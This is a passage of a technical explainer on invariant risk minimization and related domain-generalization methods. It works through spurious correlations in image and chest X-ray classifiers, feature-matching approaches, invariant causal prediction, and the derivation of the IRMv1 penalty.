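# Invariant Risk Minimization and Domain-Invariant Learning: Extrapolation Compared with Worst-Group Robustness

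## Why a model that fits its training data can fail on new data

With ordinary training, a model can fit its training data very well by relying on a pattern that doesn't hold in data from elsewhere. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), addresses this weakness by training prediction models on data from several labelled sources, such as different hospitals or countries. It keeps the features whose relation to the correct answer is the same in every source, in the hope that this relation will also hold in sources absent from training. A related family of methods, the best known of which is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), addresses the same weakness by aiming for high accuracy on rare kinds of cases that the training data already contain.

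### Risk and ordinary training

A predictor is a function f that turns an input X, such as a photograph or a chest X-ray, into a guess f(X) at the answer Y, such as the animal or the diagnosis. A loss ℓ(f(X), Y) puts a number on how bad the guess is. For a numerical answer this is usually the squared difference; for a category it can be as simple as 0 for right and 1 for wrong. The risk of f is its average loss over a whole distribution of data. For data from a source e, with E standing for the average,

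Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)].

Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because nobody has the whole distribution. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), instead pools the available examples and searches for the f that minimizes the average loss over them. This average is close to the risk if there are enough examples for the flexibility of the model, and if the training examples and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. In the imaginary dialogue that closes the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, a graduate student recalls a professor who called the second condition "the big lie in machine learning".

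### Cows, camels and spurious correlations

The same paper uses a thought experiment to show what can go wrong. Someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pastures, and most of the camel pictures show deserts. The network reaches a low training error by simply labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then misclassifies an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

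ERM does not prevent a model from relying on the grass to recognize a cow, because the loss scores a correct prediction the same whether it is based on the grass or on the animal's shape. Arjovsky and colleagues add a reason to expect this reliance. When several rules fit the data, common training procedures tend to settle on the simpler one, and a large green texture is simpler to detect than a cow.

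Suppose the pictures come from two countries, which supply equal numbers of pictures of each animal. In the first, 80% of cows stand on grass and 80% of camels on sand. In the second, both figures are 90%. The landscape rule is then right 80% of the time in the first country, 90% in the second and 85% on the pooled data. In a third country, where only 10% of cows stand on grass and 10% of camels on sand, it is right 10% of the time. The pooled accuracy alone doesn't reveal this risk, but the difference between the first two countries shows that the link between cows and grass varies from place to place.

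A correlation like this one, which holds in the training data but changes across sources, is called spurious. It is not a fluke of a small sample, because cows do stand on grass in both countries and more pictures from the same places would show the same pattern.

Shuffling data, a common practice, discards information that could warn that a model will fail on new data. The original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular version, shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This makes the two sets more alike, which suits empirical risk minimization (ERM), but it also removes the record of which patterns stay stable from one writer to the next.

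*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a real case of the cow on the beach. A commercial recognition service labeled a photograph of a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". This evidence is anecdotal, but the paper also reports a controlled test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The researchers collected 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on images from ten of those locations. Its error rate was 19% on animal pictures taken at the same ten locations on other days, and 41% at nine new locations.

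Beery and colleagues then cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removed most of the scenery. The error rate fell to 8% at the familiar locations and 20% at the new ones, which is still more than twice as high. The mix of species was similar in both sets of locations, so it probably does not explain the gap. Scenery was therefore part of the problem, but apparently not all of it. Lighting and camera position also vary from site to site.

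### Environments and groups

An environment is a source of data or a condition under which data is collected, together with the distribution of that data. Examples include camera locations, countries, writers and hospitals. Many papers call this a "domain", and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) treats the two words as synonyms.

A model can gain a lot from recognizing which environment its data came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays at one and 1.2% at the other. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is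 perfect. A network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on new patients from those systems and 0.815 at a third. Ranking patients by hospital alone already reached 0.861 on the first two systems. A separate network, trained only to identify the hospital system from the X-ray, was right more than 99.9% of the time for each of the two.

The same network scored only 0.805 and 0.733 when tested within each of the two training hospitals separately, so it did not become worse at reading X-rays at the third system, despite the fall from 0.931 to 0.815. Much of its lead on the pooled test was due to identifying each patient's hospital, which did not help elsewhere. Zech and colleagues found further support for this explanation by building training sets that differed only in how unevenly the two hospitals shared the pneumonia cases. A roughly tenfold imbalance raised performance on the pooled test,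 but the gain did not carry over to the third system. The third system's figures are imprecise because it contributed only 39 pneumonia cases.

A group, by contrast, is a subset of the data defined by attributes of the examples, usually the correct answer and one other attribute. The standard medical example is pneumothorax, a potentially life-threatening condition in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a plastic tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who looked through the network's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. He then labelled the test cases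 by whether a drain was present, and found one in 80% of the patients with pneumothorax. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 for pneumothorax without one.

The overall figure thus hid poor performance on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since those with a drain were already being treated. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) reports the same pattern in another detector, whose sensitivity (the share of sick patients it finds) dropped by 13.2% on films without tubes.

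"Hospital A" is an environment, and "sick patients without a chest drain" is a group. Hospital A treats patients with and without drains, and patients in this group turn up at every hospital. Because hospital A has both sick and healthy patients, we can measure how well a shadow on the film predicts disease there and compare the result with hospital B. Everyone in the group is sick, so the diagnosis doesn't vary with the film, and we can measure only how often the model gets these patients right.

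Newer models still have this problem. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a network by ERM on chest X-rays in which drain and pneumothorax usually appeared together. Its AUC was 0.995 on test cases where the two agreed and 0.23 where they disagreed, which means that it ranked a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one about three times out of four. The test set has only 100 images, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. When Kina and Petersen corrected the network's scores separately for patients with and without drains, the 0.23 rose to 0.73, so the network had also learned signs of the disease, but the drain had outweighed them in its scores. Their classifiers built on large pretrained image models did better, but one of these was still overconfident about patients with drains and underconfident about the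 rest.

Models trained on large collections of captioned images behave similarly even without task-specific training. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested two of them, CLIP and SigLIP 2, on Waterbirds, a standard dataset that shows land birds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds. Average accuracy was 74.5% and 72.4%, respectively. On the worst combination of bird and background, both models scored about 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

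In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in everyday photographs and assembled multiple-choice questions on 124 spurious correlations. All 15 vision-language models they tested, none newer than spring 2025, scored below random guessing on the original photographs. These scores overstate the problem because the photographs came from the mistakes of one model, GPT-4o. The model o4-mini gives a fairer comparison because it was not used in the selection. It answered 51% of the questions correctly on newly generated images that contained the misleading feature, compared with 82% on ordinary questions.

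### Two tasks: new environments and new proportions

The camera traps and the chest drains are examples of two different tasks. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, give the usual definitions. They describe all the data as a mixture of domains. Each domain d has a fixed distribution P_d, and training and test data differ only in the weights that the domains receive:

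P_train = Σ_d q_d P_d and P_test = Σ_d q′_d P_d.

In domain generalization, the test data come only from domains that were absent from training. In one of the WILDS datasets, for example, a tumour detector is trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from a different one. The usual measure of success is the average error on the test data. The task is feasible only if the new domains resemble the old ones in some way, and much of the dispute over IRM concerns what kind of resemblance is enough.

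In subpopulation shift, the training data includes every test domain, and only the proportions change. A domain might make up 5% of the training data and half or all of the test data. The usual measure is the error on the worst domain, because an average can hide poor performance on a small one. For example, a model that is right on 98% of the majority and 40% of a 5% minority still has an average accuracy of 95%. WILDS includes a dataset of online comments in which the domains are demographic groups and the model has to recognize abuse equally well for each. In this benchmark, "domain" refers both to hospitals, which are environments in the sense above, and to subpopulations, which correspond to groups.

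The boundary between the two tasks is not sharp, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. A test domain may appear in the training data so rarely that it is effectively new. Some datasets also combine the two tasks. In one, a model classifies land use from satellite images. The test images come from later years than the training images but from the same regions of the world, and the model must do well in every region.

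Mucsányi and colleagues describe two cases from an imaginary office with a face-recognition system. In the first, an employee arrives in a party costume that appears nowhere in the training pictures. In the second, she wears a coworker's jacket. The training pictures include both her face and the jacket, but rarely or never together. If a few pictures show her in that jacket, this is a subpopulation shift. If none do, the combination had zero weight in training, so the definition of subpopulation shift does not apply.

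### Structural equations and the running example

To say which new environments a model could reasonably be expected to handle, we need a description of how the data are generated, which structural equations provide. A structural equation, written with an arrow, sets the variable on the left using its causes on the right, plus some random noise of its own. It has only one direction, unlike an ordinary equation such as Y = X + 1, which can be read either way. A structural equation model is a list of these equations, one for each variable, in which no variable causes itself, directly or indirectly. Working through the list from causes to effects produces one example, and repeating this many times produces a dataset.

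An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. In the X-ray case, one equation determines whether a patient has a pneumothorax, and a later one uses that result to determine whether the patient has a drain. If a hospital starts taking all its X-rays before treatment, this replaces the second equation with "no drain" for every patient. The disease is as common as before, but the drain no longer helps predict it. Each intervention produces a new distribution and hence a new environment.

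Interventions must be limited, because prediction becomes hopeless if they can change the rule that produces Y. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore allow an intervention only if it leaves the average value of Y, given its direct causes, unchanged and introduces no causal loops into the equations. The noise in Y may grow or shrink within a finite range, and everything else may change freely.

Their small numerical example has three variables, and later sections return to it. Each environment has a number s, which sets the variance (the average squared size) of two of the three noise terms:

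- X₁ ← noise with variance s
- Y ← X₁ + noise with variance s
- X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. For example, suppose X₁ is 4. If the noise in the second equation is −1, then Y is 3, and if the noise in the third is 0.5, then X₂ is 3.5. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. The predictor must estimate Y from X₁ and X₂ with a small squared error. It is trained on two environments, one with s = 10 and one with s = 20. A later environment may have a different s, or an intervention may replace the equation for X₂, for example by setting X₂ to one million whatever the value of Y.

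## Three meanings of invariance across environments

In the running example, the spread of X₁ grows when s rises from 10 to 20, but the average of Y for a given X₁ stays equal to X₁. Whether X₁ counts as "the same in every environment" therefore depends on what we compare. Methods for learning from several environments compare different things, and some would discard X₁.

Most of these methods compare features rather than raw inputs. A function Φ, which researchers call a representation, turns the input X into features Φ(X), and a final classifier w turns the features into a prediction. There are three common conditions on the features:

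- Marginal matching: the features have the same distribution, P(Φ(X)), in every environment.
- Conditional matching: the features have the same distribution within each class, P(Φ(X) | Y), in every environment.
- Invariant prediction: the answer has the same average given the features, E[Y | Φ(X)], in every environment.

A feature can satisfy one condition and violate the others. Suppose 20% of the patients at hospital A and 40% of those at hospital B have a disease. The only feature is whether the X-ray shows a shadow, which appears in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. These rates are the same at both hospitals, so conditional matching holds. Marginal matching fails, because the shadow appears on 26% of the X-rays at A (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) and 42% at B. Invariant prediction also fails, because a patient with a shadow is sick with probability 69% at A (0.18/0.26) and 86% at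 B (0.36/0.42).

### Matching the distribution of the features

Marginal matching comes from domain adaptation, where the training data include labelled examples from a source environment and unlabelled examples from the target environment, in which people will use the model. The condition does not involve Y, so a method can enforce it without target labels. In domain generalization, where there are no target data, the same methods match the training environments to one another.

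The best-known method is domain-adversarial training, introduced in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015). It is based on a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues that bounds a classifier's error in the target environment. Apart from terms that shrink as the samples grow, the bound is the sum of three quantities: the classifier's error in the source environment, a measure of how different the two environments look, and the lowest combined error that any single classifier could reach on both.

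To estimate the difference between the environments, one can train a classifier to tell them apart. If its error rate is ε, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε). This is 0 when the classifier does no better than a coin flip and 2 when it is always right. The network in the previous section recognized the hospital system from an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time, which gives an estimate above 1.99.

Ganin and colleagues build this test into training. Their model has three parts: a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier, which guesses the environment from the features. A training step runs as follows:

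1. The extractor computes features for examples from both environments.
2. The label predictor guesses the answers for the labelled examples, and the domain classifier guesses the environment of every example.
3. The label predictor and the domain classifier each adjust their weights to reduce their own loss.
4. The extractor adjusts its weights to reduce the label loss and increase the domain loss.

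With θ for the extractor's weights, μ for the step size, and L_y and L_d for the label loss and the domain loss, the last step is

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ).

λ sets how much matching counts relative to accuracy. The minus sign in front of it is essential because a plus sign would train the extractor to make the environments easier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues insert a "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, so the model can be trained with standard software.

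One illustration of the method uses points that form two interlocking half-moons, one for each class. The target is the same shape rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. An ordinary network classified the source points accurately but got some target points wrong, while a domain-adversarial network of the same size classified both sets perfectly. However, the two classes were equally common in both environments, which favours matching.

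Other methods compare statistics of the features directly and need no domain classifier. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, use the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. With d features and covariance matrices C_S and C_T in the source and the target, their penalty is

ℓ = (1/4d²) ‖C_S − C_T‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. For the single feature X₁ in the running example, the variances are 10 and 20 and the penalty is 10²/4 = 25. For X₂ they are 21 and 41, and the penalty is 100.

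Training minimizes the classification loss plus a multiple of this penalty. Sun and Saenko point out that the penalty alone would be useless, because the network could bring it to zero by mapping every input to the same point. They chose the multiple so that the two terms were about equal at the end of training. In one of their object-recognition tests, the distance between the covariances ended up more than 100 times larger when they left the penalty out.

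A later account of the method, *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), acknowledges that the method captures only second-order statistics. Two environments can have equal covariances and still differ in their averages or in the shape of their distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a broader measure that compares the averages of a family of functions of the features. If the family is rich enough, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Feature Learning* (2018) applies MMD to several training environments at once, in the hope that features common to all of them will also suit a new one.

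### What marginal matching can destroy

Mapping every input to a single point satisfies marginal matching perfectly, but leaves a classifier no information for predicting labels. The label loss is meant to prevent this collapse, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy in the target domain. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that a classifier can make no errors in the source and still misclassify every target example, even when the feature distributions match exactly.

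In their example, the input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the answer is 1 above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the answer is 1 below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. The rule "answer 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is right in both environments. Let Φ add 1 to the source inputs and subtract 1 from the target inputs, so that both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The feature distributions now match exactly, but the correct answer at a feature value of 0.8 is 1 in the source (where x was −0.2) and 0 in the target (where x was 1.8). The answers conflict in this way at practically every feature value, so any prediction a classifier makes from Φ is right in one environment and wrong in the other, and its two error rates always add up to 1.

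In this example, each class is equally common in both environments, and the failure comes from an unlucky choice of Φ. When class proportions differ between environments, no Φ that satisfies marginal matching can avoid errors. Suppose 20% of patients are sick at hospital A and 40% at hospital B, and a model's features have exactly the same distribution at both. Its predictions depend only on the features, so it must classify the same share of patients as sick at each hospital. If that share is 20%, the model can be perfect at A, but it misses at least half of the sick patients at B. The error rate at each hospital is at least the gap between the share classified as sick and the share who are sick, so the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, whatever share is classified as sick. Features that identified every sick patient would violate marginal matching, so the model has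 to discard information about the disease.

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect matching. Let ε_A and ε_B be the error rates and Z the features, and let d be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the answers differ between the environments at least as much as the features do, then

ε_A + ε_B ≥ ½ (d(Y_A, Y_B) − d(Z_A, Z_B))².

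The proof compares the answers at A with the predictions at A, then the predictions at A with those at B, and finally the predictions at B with the answers at B. Within a hospital, the distance between the distributions of answers and predictions is at most the square root of the error rate. Between hospitals, the predictions can differ no more than the features from which the model computes them. Adding the three distances gives

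d(Y_A, Y_B) ≤ √ε_A + d(Z_A, Z_B) + √ε_B.

The bound follows because (√ε_A + √ε_B)² is at most 2(ε_A + ε_B).

For disease rates of 20% and 40%, the distance between the answers is about 0.187. If the features match exactly, the bound is ½ × 0.187², or about 0.017, which is much weaker than the 0.20 from simple counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight, and in the interval example it gives 0 where the true sum is 1. The bound is useful because it shows that the conflict is general. Some error is unavoidable unless the features differ between the environments at least as much as the answers do. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that algorithms which match features and minimize source error are "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ".

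Zhao and colleagues also ran domain-adversarial training on four pairings of three datasets of digit images with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose during the first ten or so iterations and then slowly declined, even though source accuracy kept improving. We would expect this from the theorem, but it isn't a clean test because the datasets also differ in how the digits look.

Marginal matching can still be useful. Zhao and colleagues prove that the target error is at most the source error, plus a distance between the two feature distributions, plus the disagreement between the rules that link features to answers in the two environments. If the rules agree, matching the features and fitting the source is enough for low target error. But the rules have to agree as functions of the features, not just of the raw inputs. In the interval example, a single rule fits both environments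 before Φ shifts the inputs, but no single rule fits both afterwards.

### Matching the features within each class

Conditional matching avoids the trouble with disease rates by comparing sick patients only with sick patients and healthy patients only with healthy patients. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) develop a version for neural networks in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*. They argue that in computer vision the class usually causes the image, so both P(X) and P(Y | X) are likely to change between environments. In their example, the digits in each environment are rotated by a different angle. A rotated 6 looks different from an upright one, so the images within a class change, and the probability of each digit given the image generally changes too.

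Li and colleagues' network has a feature extractor and an image classifier, as in domain-adversarial training, but it has a separate domain classifier for each class. The domain classifier for the digit 6 receives only the features of sixes and predicts which environment each came from, while the extractor is trained to make those predictions fail. Li and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case of unlimited data and flexible classifiers, this training reaches its optimum only when each class's features have the same distribution in all training environments.

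A class with few examples gives its domain classifier little training data, so a large network can easily overfit. Li and colleagues therefore add one more domain classifier that sees all classes together, weighted to be equally common. At hospital A, where 20% of patients are sick, each sick patient would get a weight of 2.5 and each healthy one 0.625. At hospital B the weights would be 1.25 and about 0.83. Both hospitals then count as half sick and half healthy, so this classifier can't use the difference in disease rates to identify the hospital. The extractor is trained to minimize the classification loss while making the hospitals harder for all the domain classifiers to tell apart.

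The method requires labels from every environment it matches. In domain generalization, the training environments all have labels, but in domain adaptation the target environment has none. Some adaptation methods use the model's own predictions instead.

Even with perfect conditional matching, the right prediction in a new environment depends on how common each class is there. With balanced classes, a patient with the shadow has a 90% chance of disease. At a third hospital where 5% of patients are sick, the chance is 32%. Li and colleagues therefore claim that features and classes have the same joint distribution in the target only if its classes are balanced, as they are in the reweighted training data. They also expect reliable results on unbalanced targets if the features nearly determine the class, because class proportions then matter little.

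### Invariant causal prediction

The condition on E[Y | Φ(X)] grew out of research on finding causes. If interventions change other variables but leave the structural equation for Y alone, then Y depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this property to find those causes by looking for sets of variables whose relation to Y stays the same.

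Their main version assumes that some set of variables S* predicts Y linearly, with the same coefficients everywhere. The remaining noise must be independent of those variables and have the same distribution in every environment. The direct causes of Y form such a set under the conditions just given, provided that no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. The method has four steps:

1. Take every subset of the variables, including the empty set, and fit a linear regression of Y on it.
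2. Test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments, for example by fitting the regression on all environments but one and checking its predictions on the one left out.
3. Reject the subsets that fail the test at a chosen significance level α, such as 5%.
4. Report the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

A variant of the running example shows why the last step takes the variables common to all remaining subsets. In this variant, the variance of X₁ changes from 10 to 20 between environments, while the noise in Y keeps a variance of 10. The empty set fails the test, because the variance of Y changes from 20 to 30. The subset {X₁} passes, with a coefficient of 1 and an error variance of 10 in both environments. The subset {X₂} fails, because its coefficient changes from 0.952 to 0.968. But {X₁, X₂} also passes, with coefficients of 1/11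 and 10/11 in both environments, because the link from Y to X₂ is the same in both. Only X₁ belongs to both remaining subsets, so the method correctly reports it.

The difference between 0.952 and 0.968 is small, and with little data the test could miss it. Then {X₂} would remain as well, no variable would belong to all three subsets, and the method would report nothing. The method tends to err by reporting too few variables. Peters and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every variable reported belongs to S*. This is because a valid test rejects S* with probability at most α, and as long as S* remains, any variable that belongs to every remaining subset must be in S*. The method is not guaranteed to find all the causes. With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set normally passes and the method reports nothing. Additional environments can only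 increase the number of identifiable causes.

The method is poorly suited to images. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit has 784 variables and therefore about 10²³⁶ subsets, too many to test. A faster search would not help much, because probably no subset of pixels is the right one. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation happens between the objects in front of the camera rather than between pixels. A cow's shape can appear anywhere in the picture, so recognizing it requires a function that combines many pixels, but the method can only keep or drop individual pixels.

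Invariant causal prediction fails in the original running example, which has just two variables. The variance of the noise in Y changes from 10 to 20 between environments, along with that of X₁. The regression on X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments but a different error variance, so with enough data the test rejects it. The test also rejects the other three subsets of variables.

### Why IRM requires invariant prediction

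The condition on E[Y | Φ(X)] is weaker than the one Peters and colleagues test, because it allows the noise to vary as long as the average stays the same. The table below applies all three conditions to the original running example. Each cell gives the value for s = 10 and then for s = 20.

| Feature | Variance of the feature | Feature given Y | Average of Y given the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 10; 20 | mean Y/2 in both, variance 5; 10 | X₁; X₁ |
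| X₂ | 21; 41 | mean Y in both, variance 1; 1 | 0.952 X₂; 0.976 X₂ |
| A constant | 0; 0 | the same constant | 0; 0 |

Neither X₁ nor X₂ satisfies marginal matching. No nonzero linear combination of the two has the same variance in both environments. Some nonlinear features do match, such as the sign of X₁, but they discard much of the information X₁ contains about Y.

Conditional matching does worse in this example. It rejects X₁, the cause of Y, and accepts X₂, which becomes useless for predicting Y when an intervention sets it to one million. If the training data included such an intervention, conditional matching would reject both variables. Invariant prediction is the only one of the three conditions that accepts X₁ and rejects X₂.

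It also accepts the constant, because Y averages zero in both environments. At the two hospitals it would reject a constant, because the average of Y, which is the share of sick patients, is 20% at one and 40% at the other. The matching conditions accept a constant in every case. None of the conditions can therefore serve as a training objective alone, and each method also optimizes for accuracy.

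If class proportions are the same in every environment, conditional matching implies the other two conditions. The joint distribution of features and answers equals P(Y) × P(Φ(X) | Y), so it is then the same in every environment, as Li, Gong and colleagues (2018) note in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*. It also equals P(Φ(X)) × P(Y | Φ(X)), so both of these factors are the same too. Marginal matching with equal class proportions does not guarantee the same joint distribution, as the interval example shows. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that conditional matching could in principle do as well as IRM on their own image test, which uses digits in misleading colours, because the digit shapes and class proportions are the same in all its environments. They add that it would fail if the mix of digits changed.

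Arjovsky and colleagues chose invariant prediction because of what an optimal classifier predicts. With squared error, it predicts the average of Y given the features, and much the same is true with the usual classification loss. If this average is the same in every environment, a single classifier w is best in all of them, at least for feature values that occur in each. IRM makes this a training requirement and learns Φ instead of searching through subsets of variables, so it can look for features that are not themselves input variables. It also doesn't need a causal graph. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which holds across experiments even though it is hard to say which of its quantities causes which.

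Invariant prediction has a drawback when the answer causes the features. The shadow on the X-ray is a real sign of disease and equally reliable at both hospitals, but invariant prediction requires rejecting the shadow because the disease rates differ. If the shadow is the only input, no representation satisfies the condition, because the difference in disease rates rules out a constant too.

How often this matters depends on where the labels come from. In the dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues, one student recalls Bernhard Schölkopf's argument that in handwriting the digit the writer has in mind causes the pixels, so P(Y | X) may well vary. The other replies that in most image datasets people choose the label by looking at the picture, so the picture causes the label. If annotators at both hospitals read films by the same standard, the probability of each label given the whole film stays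 the same however many patients are sick. If the label comes from a biopsy, the disease causes the shadow, and the probability of disease given the shadow depends on how common the disease is.

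## The invariant risk minimization objective and how it is trained

Arjovsky and colleagues combine invariant prediction with accuracy in an optimization problem over the representation Φ and the final classifier w:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the condition that w minimizes the risk on top of Φ in every training environment e.

The predictor w∘Φ computes the features and then applies w to them. Arjovsky and colleagues call w a classifier even when Y is a number. Without the condition, the problem would be ERM with equal weight on each environment.

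In the running example, if Φ keeps only X₁, the best classifier multiplies it by 1 in both environments, and the risks are 10 and 20, for a total of 30. If Φ is a constant, the best prediction is 0 in both environments and the total risk is 60. If Φ keeps X₂, alone or with X₁, the best classifier differs between the environments, so no single w is optimal in both. IRM therefore selects the predictor Ŷ = X₁.

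ERM instead selects Ŷ = X₁/16 + 15X₂/16, with risks of 0.92 and 0.96, which total one sixteenth of IRM's training risk. But if an intervention sets X₂ to one million, the ERM prediction is about 937,500 regardless of Y, while the risk of Ŷ = X₁ doesn't change. IRM gives up accuracy in the training environments for protection against such interventions.

The problem is hard to solve for a neural network because it has two levels. Every change in Φ changes the best classifier in each environment, so an exact method would have to retrain a classifier for every environment after each update of Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive a practical version, IRMv1, that has only one level. It remains the usual choice, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification.

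### From a condition to a penalty

The derivation starts by replacing the condition with a penalty:

Σₑ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e)].

D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy. Setting λ = 0 gives ERM, and increasing λ penalizes violations of the invariance condition more heavily.

Arjovsky and colleagues use the running example to show that the squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment is a bad penalty, though it is an obvious choice for D. The distance is easy to compute with squared error and a linear classifier, because the best classifier then has a formula, wᵉ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY]. Let the features be X₁ and cX₂, where c sets how strongly X₂ is present, and let w give them weights of 1 and 0. A good penalty would be zero at c = 0 and grow as c moves away from zero.

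The distance does nearly the opposite, growing as c shrinks towards zero and dropping to zero only at exactly c = 0. At s = 10, the best classifier gives the two features weights of 1/11 and 10/(11c), since a fainter copy of X₂ needs a larger weight to have the same effect. The squared distance is then (10/11)²(1 + 1/c²), which is 1.7 at c = 1, 83 at c = 0.1 and more than 8,000 at c = 0.01. Gradient descent takes small steps towards lower values, so it would move away from the right answer, c = 0.

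The trouble comes from inverting a matrix that is close to singular when c is small. Without the inversion, the best classifier is the one that satisfies the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY]. Arjovsky and colleagues penalize the squared difference between the two sides:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

In the example, this equals 100c², which is 100 at c = 1, 1 at c = 0.1 and 0.01 at c = 0.01. It is continuous, and it is zero only when w is optimal for that environment.

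### Why the classifier can stay fixed at 1

Training can still push this penalty toward zero without making the model any more invariant. If it divides the features by 1,000 and multiplies w by 1,000, the predictions and the risk stay the same, but the penalty falls by a factor of a million.

The remedy is to fix w in advance and train only Φ. In principle, this loses no generality, because Φ can absorb any rescaling or other invertible change of the classifier. The fixed classifier can even use only the first feature. The other features are then unnecessary, so Φ can output a single number, the prediction itself, and w can be the number 1.

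For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that nothing is lost by this. Let v be the vector of weights on the inputs, and let ∇Rᵉ(v) be the gradient, which lists the derivative of the risk with respect to each weight. Their Theorem 4 assumes that the risks are convex and differentiable. It states that v is an invariant predictor for some linear representation exactly when

v · ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment e.

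The left side is the rate at which the risk changes when a common factor w multiplies all the weights, measured at w = 1. Under this condition, therefore, scaling every prediction slightly up or down does not reduce the risk in any environment.

The proof has two directions. First, suppose that v consists of a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment. Rescaling the classifier gives another classifier on the same features, which can't have a lower risk, so the derivative must be zero. Conversely, suppose that the derivative is zero in every environment, and take the output of v as the only feature. A linear classifier on this feature multiplies it by a constant. Since the risk is convex in that constant and its derivative is zero at 1, a constant of 1 is optimal in every environment.

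With squared error, the derivative of the risk with respect to w at w = 1 is 2(E[Φ²] − E[ΦY]), which is twice the gap in the normal equations for a single feature. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use the squared derivative as the penalty, which also works for other losses. The result is IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²] over Φ, with the derivative taken at w = 1.

If the model has several outputs, such as one score per class, the same w multiplies all of them. In classification, w controls confidence. Multiplying the scores by 2 makes the probabilities more extreme but leaves the predicted class unchanged. The penalty is positive if rescaling the scores would reduce the loss in some environment, meaning that the model is overconfident or underconfident there on average.

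This test is weaker than the original condition because it compares Φ only with its own multiples. Suppose a model outputs a score of 0, or a 50% chance of disease, for every patient at the two hospitals with disease rates of 20% and 40%. Any multiple of 0 is 0, so the penalty is zero, even though a constant output violates invariant prediction across these hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the risk term to rule out such a model. They leave open whether other non-invariant predictors could satisfy both terms.

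### The running example by hand

A linear predictor in the running example has the form Ŷ = aX₁ + bX₂. Substituting the structural equations into Y − Ŷ gives

(1 − a − b) × X₁ + (1 − b) × (noise in Y) − b × (noise in X₂).

The three terms are independent, with variances proportional to s, s and 1, so the risk is

R(a, b) = s[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b².

Its derivatives are

∂R/∂a = −2s(1 − a − b),

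∂R/∂b = −2s(1 − a − b) − 2s(1 − b) + 2b.

To apply the theorem, multiply the first by a and the second by b, add them, and set the sum to zero. After division by 2, this gives

b² = s[(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b)].

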